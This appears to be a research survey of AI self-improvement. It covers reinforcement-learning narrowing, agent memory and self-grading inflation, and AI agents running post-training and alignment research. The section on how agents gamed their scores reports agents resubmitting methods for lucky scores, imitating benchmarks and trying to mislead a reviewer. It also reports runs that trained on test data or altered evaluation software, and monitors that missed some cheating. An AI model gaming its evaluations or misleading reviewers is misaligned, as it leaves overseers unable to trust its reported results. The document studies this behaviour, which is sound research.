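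Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training lets models solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

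pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but worse when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a harder set, two other trained models led their base models by nearly 30% with one attempt but also fell behind with enough attempts.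 As training continued, the score on one attempt rose while the score on 256 attempts fell.

With so many attempts, a base model might reach a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, the set of school problems that Zhou used. At least one attempt had sound reasoning on 24 of 25 problems for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. The pattern also held in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible. They concluded that RLVR had made existing solutions easier to find without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's output did add new solutions.

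The measure is a poor guide to how useful the models are. A person who needs one answer is better off with the trained model, unless a checker can pick the right answer out of 128. The lost solutions matter more for a self-improvement loop, which often has such a checker.

### What the replies found

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training instead of comparing totals. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new ones.

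The study then restricted training to problems with a particular success rate. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised the score on 256 attempts above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates could lower the score, and the drop tended to be larger when the success rate was higher. This suggests that much of the narrowing comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

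Both findings may be right, because a model that fails at a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256. But with eight attempts at each of 10,000 such problems, it would succeed about eight times, and training could build on those successes. Whether the result counts as a new ability or an existing one made more likely depends largely on how many attempts the base model gets.

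If the chance of success is zero, the checker never has a right answer to reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a formal proof that methods of this kind then make no progress. It describes an emerging consensus that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model on problems it already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. It also cites researchers who report that unfamiliar tasks and long enough training can lead to new solutions. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and called for more training and more interaction with an environment.

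Penalizing wrong answers without rewarding right ones does not favour any one solution, so it might help avoid narrowing. But *AGPO* (2026), which proposes a training method that treats right and wrong answers differently, points out that penalties alone give a weak model too little information about what a correct solution looks like.

### When an outside signal preserves variety

New human data can restore the rare cases that a model no longer produces, but only if the data includes those cases and keeps arriving in sufficient quantity. Adding a thousand examples of common questions will do little to improve the model's answers to rare ones.

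Tests and answer keys keep wrong answers out of the training data, but they reward every right answer equally and do nothing to preserve unusual ones. Suppose 90% of a model's correct solutions to a problem use one method and 10% use another. In a batch of eight correct solutions, there is a 43% chance that the second method does not appear. Training on that batch reinforces only the first method, which makes the second even less likely to appear next time. Over repeated rounds, the model's correct solutions can narrow to one method.

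Game rules can support a wider search. Go programs have discovered new strategies by playing against themselves. Zenil accepts AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned this way, as a case of improvement without outside data. The rules determine the correct result of every game, including games unlike any that people have played. The opponent improves along with the program, so a winning strategy may stop working, and the program then has to find another. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't create this pressure once the model can solve them.

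A loop with tests can imitate part of this by moving on to problems the model rarely solves, as the overtraining results suggest. It can also keep unusual solutions outside the model's weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept them in an archive and performed worse without it. If the checker is a language model, it may not provide an outside signal, as in Zhou's experiment.

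## Agents that learn from a memory of past attempts

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive preserves whole programs, but many agents keep written notes instead. A base model's weights do not change while it works. During a task, the harness includes the earlier steps in the model's input, but the next task begins without them. Notes that persist between tasks carry lessons over without retraining, and people can read them. They also create a self-improvement loop, since each attempt adds notes that change how the agent approaches later tasks.

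### Storing, scoring, retrieving and reusing

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory of short written lessons for agents that use websites and repair software. Each task goes through five steps.

1. The harness searches the memory for similar earlier tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. It sees the task and a record of the attempt, but no correct answer.
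4. A model writes lessons from the attempt, which are strategies if it succeeded and warnings if it failed.
5. The harness adds these lessons to the memory without revising the older ones.

The lessons became more sophisticated over time. Early lessons on finding a user's information were about which links to look for. Later ones were about using search and filters to make sure the agent had found everything, and comparing the result with what the task required.

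On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, the memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.6 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 3.4. Lessons from failed attempts also helped on WebArena's shopping tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures.

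The judge in step 3 was right only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. To find out how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced its verdicts with correct ones and then reversed some at random. The agent's success rate was similar for any judge accuracy between 70% and 90%. But random errors are relatively harmless, because a bad strategy that comes up repeatedly will usually be marked as a failure. If the agent and its judge share a misconception, the judge may approve the same bad strategy every time.

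### How wrong memories gain influence

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that grade their own attempts. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%. The inflated scores go into memory, where they can affect many later tasks. Zhou's self-play study found a similar bias in training, but here the bias causes harm without changing any weights.

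Inflated scores affect retrieval if the harness favours memories with high scores. Suppose its chance of choosing a memory is proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the stored score and T is a temperature. A lower temperature favours high scores more strongly. If there are R right memories with a score of 1 and W wrong ones with an inflated score of b, the share of retrievals that are wrong is

W × e^(b/T) / (W × e^(b/T) + R × e^(1/T)).

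With 10 wrong memories, 90 right ones and a temperature of 0.5, correct scoring would give the wrong memories a score of 0. Their share would be

10 / (10 + 90 × 7.39) = 1.5%.

If inflation raises their score to 0.8, it becomes

10 × 4.95 / (10 × 4.95 + 90 × 7.39) = 6.9%.

Inflated scores make the wrong memories 4.7 times as influential. These memories make up 10% of the memory. Correct scores would have held their share of the influence well below that, and inflation undoes nearly two-thirds of the reduction. At a temperature of 0.2, their share would rise from 0.07% to 3.9%, which is a smaller share but a much larger relative increase.

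Inflation can also affect how much the agent trusts a retrieved memory. Many harnesses choose memories only by their similarity to the new task, so the scores do not affect retrieval. But if the agent sees the scores, it may rely more on a memory marked as right. If it gives such a memory twice the weight of one marked as wrong, a wrong memory marked as right has twice the influence it should have. If scores affect both retrieval and trust, the two factors multiply, and the wrong memory in this example would have 9.4 times the influence it should have.

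### What corrected scores achieved

Asadolahi and colleagues tested the trust effect on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 plain-language questions that an agent has to turn into database queries. For each question, the harness retrieved the four most similar past attempts and showed the agent the grades it had given them. The agent had graded 76% of its wrong queries as correct.

They then ran the same agent with LUCID, a correction method whose checks don't require the correct answer. LUCID changed a stored grade from right to wrong if the query failed, gave different results when run twice, or returned nothing when the question called for an answer. It also did so if the query searched for a name that was not in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied the name from an unrelated memory.

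The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% when the scores in memory were corrected. Each memory figure is the average of two runs that had the questions in different orders. The correction added 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in both runs.

Inflation reduced the benefit of memory, but the agent still answered about 25 more questions correctly with the flawed memory than with none. Although 42% of the attempts marked as right in that memory were wrong, most were right, and even a wrong query can show the agent how a database names its tables.

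About 90% of the attempts that LUCID flagged were wrong, though it missed many other wrong attempts. This kind of correction can work even if it misses errors, as long as most of its flags are right. LUCID also gave the system information that the self-grades lacked. An agent might have gained as much by using the same checks to repair each query before answering, but Asadolahi and colleagues did not report that comparison.

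They also argue that errors compound, because wrong memories cause new wrong answers that the agent then stores. The agent's error rate was 32% when it retrieved no wrong memories marked as right, and 61% when it retrieved only such memories. They predicted from these rates that 45% of the memories marked as right would eventually be wrong, compared with 28% if errors did not feed back. The measured share was 42%.

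This match is weaker evidence for compounding than it seems. The 28% figure assumes an agent that only ever sees good memories. The agent without memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the grader accepted 76% of its wrong queries and 90% of its right ones, as it did with memory, the share of wrong queries among those accepted would be

0.476 × 0.76 / (0.476 × 0.76 + 0.524 × 0.90) = 43%.

A lenient grader alone could therefore explain the contamination. The link between wrong memories and new errors may also arise partly because similar questions can contain the same trap. The link held among easy, medium and hard questions separately, but this doesn't rule out shared traps, because questions of equal difficulty can contain different ones.

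### Why a stronger grader was not enough

One remedy is to have a better model regrade the memory. Asadolahi and colleagues tried this on 300 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to factual questions. Haiku had marked 144 of its answers as right, but only 15 of those were. The correlation between its scores and the truth was 0.22, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The table shows how several graders compared.

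| Grader | Correlation of its errors with the original inflation | Correlation of corrected scores with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of all three | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4 improved the scores only slightly. It had more knowledge than Claude Haiku 4.5, but it tended to overrate the same answers. Averaging the three models' ratings did not help much either, because it removes only the errors they do not share.

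A formula shows why independence matters. Suppose a grader's errors repeat a fraction β (beta) of the original inflation and are otherwise random. The harness moves every stored score towards the grader's verdict by whatever proportion works best. It then removes this share of the variance in inflation between memories:

(1 − β)² × V / ((1 − β)² × V + N),

where V is the original variance in inflation and N is the variance of the grader's random errors. If V and N are equal, a grader with fully independent errors (β = 0) removes half the variance. One that repeats 80% of the inflation removes only about 4%. If β is 1 or more, any correction makes the scores worse. Rescaling all the scores by a fixed rule cannot solve the problem either, because a right and a wrong memory with the same score would still have the same score afterwards.

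The experiment does not show that every stronger model would fail, since all three came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. The checker that did so well could look up facts, which is almost the same as having the answer key, and few open-ended tasks offer a source like that.

### Memories that get worse with rewriting

Correct grades do not guarantee a useful memory. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles it had already solved without memory. The puzzles were based on ARC-AGI, a test where the solver must infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The model received the solutions one at a time and updated its written lessons after each. After repeated passes through the puzzles, it solved only about 54% of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at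 once, it still solved all 19.

They repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles may have favoured the version without memory, but it cannot explain the drop between the first and tenth passes. After ten passes, the model failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs.

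Newer models that managed their own memory also declined after an initial gain. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% without memory to a peak of 58% and then to 48% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and then to 18%. Part of each decline is probably due to chance, since each peak is the highest of many scores. But DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each ended 10 percentage points below their scores without memory.

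To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| It could rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| It could only add lessons, but saw the old ones | 50.0% |
| It could add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| It could only add lessons, and did not see the old ones | 70.0% |
| It kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

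Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that the influence of old lessons on new ones did more harm than rewriting, which they call the most damaging step. Preventing rewriting added 7 points, and hiding the old lessons as well added another 20. A mistaken lesson can distort the next one even if the model never edits the mistaken one. Even the first version of a lesson loses information from the original records, which is why those records did best.

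The model often wrote a single lesson for puzzles that needed different methods, or left out when a lesson applied. When it saw only one kind of puzzle, its lessons became so specific that they failed on simple variations. When the agent could choose between keeping records and writing lessons, it mostly kept records, and it did about as well when it could not write lessons.

Lessons can work better than original records. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests on WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 48.8% with ReasoningBank, which stored lessons, and 42.1% with an existing method that stored records of successful attempts. ReasoningBank's lessons came from failures as well as successes, and it added new ones without rewriting the old, which avoided one of the problems in the table. Zhang and colleagues put all the stored records into the model's input, which becomes impractical as records accumulate.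 A long-running agent will eventually have to condense or delete some of them.

### Recuris and its tested updates

In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to make memory updates safer by testing each one before accepting it. Their system, Recuris, changes only the agent's memory system, not the base model. The memory system consists of stored skills, a way of tracking the current task's goals, rules for when to show the agent a skill, and checks on whether a goal is complete.

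For example, a customer asks a shop's agent to return three items and exchange an e-reader for another version. In one test, an ordinary agent confirmed both requests but carried out neither. Recuris lists both requests as pending. When the agent drafts the return, Recuris shows it the skill for returns before letting it proceed, and does the same for the exchange. It marks each request as done only when the shop's software sends a matching receipt.

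When the agent fails at a task, a separate agent reads a record of the goals, skills, actions and results at each step. This second agent decides which parts of the memory system to repair and edits only those. Recuris then tests the new version on the failed tasks and on some others, and keeps it only if it fixes the failures without doing worse on the other tasks. The separate agent and the test procedure never change.

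The detailed record makes failures easier to diagnose. Yu and colleagues deliberately broke one part of the memory system and asked a model to identify it. The model's average accuracy was 13.0% when told only that the task had failed, 37.0% with an ordinary transcript and 64.8% with the full record. Always naming the same part would have scored 33.3%.

The main results come from τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Yu and colleagues developed the memory from the failures of one model, Doubao 2.0 Pro, and then gave it unchanged to others. On 114 retail tasks, it raised Doubao's success rate from 58.1% to 81.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58.3% to 76.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 72.4% to 87.9%. The system had used 28 of these tasks to write or test updates to the memory. On the other 86, eight of the nine versions tested raised Doubao's success rate by 9 to 17 points. The ninth was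 connected incorrectly, so the agent never used it.

Across four benchmarks, Recuris improved the score in 35 of 37 combinations of model and benchmark, but the 95% interval excluded zero for only 12 of those gains. Much of the retail gain came from tracking unfinished work within a task. Doubao scored 60.1% with the stored skills alone, 82.0% with this tracking alone and 83.6% with both. The tracking had been improved from earlier failures, so it still counts as a lasting change to the system, but it differs from a growing collection of lessons.

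Memory helped less when tasks had little in common. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of varied command-line tasks, 13 attempts to develop a shared memory produced no accepted update. Yu and colleagues then let the system learn from its failures on a single task and try that task again. With the initial memory unchanged, allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved from 32.2% to 58.6%. Learning between attempts raised it to 60.9%, which is only two more tasks.

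### The evaluator becomes the next limit

Recuris's tests could not reliably distinguish good memory updates from bad ones. They used about a dozen tasks, and the score of an unchanged memory could vary by up to 12 points between runs. One update that the tests rejected improved performance by 11.9 points on a separate set of 86 tasks. In another run, the system ignored the part of the test meant to catch harm to other tasks. That part would have rejected two of the three updates, but all three updated versions of the memory beat the initial one by at least 14.5 points on the separate tasks.

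More test tasks would help, but halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many. Even with 86 tasks and four attempts at each, two runs of the same memory could differ by about 7 points in either direction by chance. Reducing that to 3.5 points would take about 340 tasks. A loop that improves its memory in small steps would need even more.

Recuris also did little of the rewriting that caused trouble in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Its eight accepted updates added 51 skills, revised two and removed none. The runs were also short, with at most four rounds on the retail tasks. In the best run, the success rate on the separate tasks rose from 54.1% to 71.5% in two rounds and later fell to 63.4%. These results show that careful updates can help, but not that a memory can keep improving over hundreds of updates.

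Better memory therefore removes part of the limit on self-improvement, and the rest depends on the evaluator. Memory can stop an agent from losing useful experience, which happened even when Zhang and colleagues supplied correct solutions. But the system still has to determine which attempts succeeded and which updates helped, and this requires evidence whose errors are independent of its own. Even a receipt from a shop's software can be misleading. In one failure that Recuris later learned from, the agent exchanged an item for the same item, and the software confirmed the exchange.

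## Agents that carry out AI research

The systems described so far improve code, memory or training data within a research process that people designed. Agents can now also run much of that process by choosing an approach, carrying out experiments and deciding what to try next. They must therefore judge whether a whole line of work deserves more time. Diversity now also includes the range of research strategies they consider. Experiments from 2026 tested agents on work ranging from raising a benchmark score to writing a conference paper.

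### Agents that train other models

Post-training turns a model that has only learned to continue text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 attempts by agents to do this without human help, taken from the public records of a benchmark called PostTrainBench. In each attempt, an agent had ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor to improve a small model (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) on one of seven tests.

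The agents could handle the whole process. They trained a model at least once in 900 of the attempts, for a total of 5,111 training runs. Where the records contain both a starting and a final score, the average across the seven tests rose from 10.4% to 23.0%. The largest gain was in calling software functions correctly, from 17.5% to 42.5%. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the average rose only from zero to 1.4%.

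Lim and colleagues then compared each training run with the next one in the same attempt. They counted a change of strategy if the agent switched to a different training algorithm, type of data source or sequence of training stages. Agents changed strategy in 74 of 3,557 comparisons (2.1%), and in only 44 of the attempts. Otherwise they adjusted details such as the learning rate, the mix of data or the format of the answers.

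An agent's usual strategy depended more on its software than on the task. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Code applied supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, to all of the model's weights in about 81% of the attempts that involved training. Agents using OpenAI's Codex trained only a small set of added weights in about 90% of such attempts. The same difference appeared with every test and every base model.

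The 2.1% figure probably misses some changes, because Lim and colleagues could identify the source of the data in fewer than half of the supervised training runs. But the source changed in only 38 of the 1,401 pairs of runs where it was known. A low rate is not a fault in itself, because switching uses up limited time, and in the few cases where agents changed algorithms, the score sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

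### What it took to change a strategy

Lim and colleagues tested what would make an agent reconsider by running Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, three times per setting. They first gave the agent more experience to draw on: a journal of its experiments, a library of advice from open-source projects, and a second agent that analysed each trained model and suggested what to do next. The average score rose from 64.7% to 77.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 22.0% to 62.8% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Removing the second agent hurt performance the most, lowering the HumanEval score to 42.6%.

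The strategy hardly changed, however. Lim and colleagues examined one run per test and found that the main agent had followed all 22 suggestions about details and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, the second agent recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of its 14 evaluations. The main agent wrote a program for this but never ran it, and instead used example answers to train 14 variations.

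This setup also used two to eight times as many tokens as the agent alone. On AIME 2025, it used nearly eight times as many and solved one more problem in the best run, which could easily be luck. Lim and colleagues conclude that more reasoning does not fix a poor strategy. But they increased computing and experience together, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of computing alone.

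Human guidance had a clearer effect. Before training began on AIME 2025, a person told the agent to spend most of its time on reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. The agent did so and dropped the supervised stage after finding that the model did not need it. In the best run, the trained model solved 4 of the 30 problems with eight attempts at each. But the guided runs peaked early, and most of their later training scored zero. The agent kept adjusting the same settings and did not return to its best saved model.

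In a final experiment, Lim and colleagues restarted each of three completed runs twice from the middle. In one restart they told the agent to reconsider its strategy, and in the other they named a strategy for it to switch to.

| What happened after the restart point | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent continued as it originally had | 47.8% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| It was told to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
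| It was told which strategy to use | 65.2% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

When told which strategy to use, the agent scored up to 17.4 points higher than in its original run. When told only to reconsider, it chose to continue with supervised fine-tuning every time. The agent could therefore carry out a better strategy but did not choose one on its own. The researchers picked the restart points and the alternative strategies after seeing how the runs had ended, so the gains show how much a well-informed adviser could help rather than the effect of a typical change of strategy.

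### Two research questions without a score

In PostTrainBench, agents try to raise a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that have no such score. The questions were the central ones from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same problems, graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

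One question was whether a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, consists of separate traits that researchers can control by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when a model becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data changes harmlessly, and it has to work without access to the right answers.

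Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of credit for the model, additional computing for experiments, and web access. The researchers extended the five-day deadline by one day. They also fixed a software fault and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no advice on the research.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a paper more convincing, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

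Both agents gave up ideas too easily. The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours it had tested one, seen some encouraging results and dropped the other two. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small or artificial tests. It had more than 100 hours left but spent them supporting a negative result. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, so they rejected their best ideas after weak tests and were left with the least interesting ones. Each finished with more than half of its model credit unspent.

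### How the agents handled criticism

Both agents could get feedback from a model that saw only the finished paper and from three outside AI reviewing tools. That model never recommended acceptance. In the alarm project, ten rounds of revision each ended in a "weak reject".

These reviews included many of the objections that the human experts later raised. One objection was that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not prove that no measure could work. But the reviews mixed such basic problems with many small ones, and the agents responded to both by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, without redesigning the experiments or starting again. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

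The experts gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original alarm paper, objected that the agent had tried only a few signals from inside the model before concluding that no such signal could help. David Africa, an author of the persona paper, thought that the choice of data and experiments was poorly justified and that the results reflected choices made after the fact. Both found the writing very hard to follow. The papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough to reject them without review.

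Two cases can show that these failures happen, but not how often. An agent that succeeded on half of such questions would still have a one-in-four chance of failing both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found many of the same weaknesses, although that agent used up its credit in just over two days and made more use of real data. The second run makes it less likely that a fault in one agent's software explains the failures, but the evidence still covers only two questions.

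The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation, though they withheld the detailed records of one project. The experiment had no human comparison, so it does not show what a researcher could have done in six days.

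### Weak models that supervise strong ones

Researchers at Anthropic got much better results by giving agents a numerical target. Their first project was in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. If future models become more capable than their human supervisors, the supervisors will have to train them with unreliable judgments. Researchers imitate this situation by having a small, weak model label the training data for a stronger one. The goal is for the strong model to learn the task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

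Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

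Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model trains on the weak model's labels instead, a PGR of 0.23 means it reaches 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. People had supplied the problem, the data, the scoring system, tools for training models and working versions of the earlier methods. The agents proposed new methods, tested them, and shared their code and findings.

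The comparison favours the agents. They had far more working hours than the two people, who only tuned existing methods. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR each time, so the 0.97 is a development score, and part of it may come from luck or from adapting to the test.

### Ten failures with public benchmarks

A later Anthropic project aimed to reduce ten known failures of language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), deception, hallucination, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents designed ways to train open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could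 use about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

For each failure, people chose three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share achieved = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven results. If a method achieves 40%, 40% and 10% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 30% but the geometric mean is about 25%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

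The agents raised the score for all ten failures. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see results and revise their ideas. The agents' best method also had the highest score of roughly 150 methods, so luck probably raised its score. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The result is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but not that they have better ideas than experienced researchers.

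### Whether different starting points helped

The first project tested agents with and without assigned research directions. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, these directions were deliberately vague. Agents that each started from a different direction improved faster and reached a higher final score. Agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions.

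Wen and colleagues measured this by sorting the agents' ideas into 11 families and calculating the entropy of the distribution,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of agents working on each family. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is 3.17 bits. If they all work on the same one, it is zero. Entropy stayed higher with assigned directions, so diversity and performance rose together.

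The August study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, did not find the same benefit. The 30 runs that started from human ideas performed about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. Diversity stayed roughly constant or fell slightly during the runs while scores improved, but it changed too little to show much about its effect.

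One possible explanation is that the later agents already had other sources of ideas. Before each project, four agents surveyed the research literature for the others to use. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed this survey from a project on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the forum where agents shared their findings lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each condition only once, so these differences are weak evidence. The later project also used a newer model, which may have needed less help.

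Requiring novel ideas had mixed effects. In two further projects, an agent could test a method only if a model judged it novel enough. The final methods scored at least as well as the usual ones. But in a separate audit, the novel method for reducing power-seeking did much better than the usual one, while the novel method for reducing sycophancy did worse.

### How the agents gamed their scores

In the weak-to-strong project, agents found ways to predict the right labels without solving the research problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most frequent answer was usually correct. On programming questions, they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also repeated training with different random starting values and picked the best result. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the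 limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours.

The August study had stricter controls. Before each method could run, a model read its code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another monitor later searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In ten, it had written training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result.

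The true rate may be higher, because the monitor could count only what it detected. It also ran on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Lim and colleagues found more serious problems when they tried a newer model, Claude Fable 5, in six preliminary post-training runs. Some runs trained on test data or changed the official evaluation software, which raised the reported scores without improving the trained model.

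### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Wen and colleagues took two methods that agents had found on the chatbot task and tried them on mathematics and programming. The better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, according to figures from Anthropic quoted in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the company's co-founder Jack Clark. The programming score was still twice the human result. The other method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where the strong model's own predictions were less reliable.

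A test on Anthropic's own systems was less successful. The researchers used one of the agents' better methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, to train Claude Sonnet 4. The method improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they had not found a good way to extract the model's preferences, but they also note that the agents' methods tend to depend on features of the data and models used to develop them.

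The methods from the August study carried over more consistently. For each of the ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods still helped when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also improved on the original model in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that uses AI to stage difficult conversations and look for bad behaviour. The methods were chosen without Petri, so these tests were a proper audit, although Petri's automated grader may share some of the biases of those used in the search.

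The variety of benchmarks probably contributed to this success. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the resulting method did not generalize well. With several benchmarks, a trick that works on just one gains the agent little or nothing.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried the approach on a model close to the limit of current ability. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on a Petri score covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The 65% is a development score because here Sonnet was trying to raise the Petri score directly. The early version had also received some alignment training beforehand. The experiment resembles recursive self-improvement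 in that one Claude model improved a stronger one, but the training improved the stronger model's behaviour, not its ability to do research.

### Why a numerical target made such a difference

In Anthropic's projects, people had decided in advance what would count as progress, and agents could test ideas quickly. An agent could try several directions and compare their scores, so it did not need to know beforehand which was most promising. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had no such measure. When an early test failed, they had to judge whether the idea was wrong or the test was too small, and they usually concluded that the idea was wrong.

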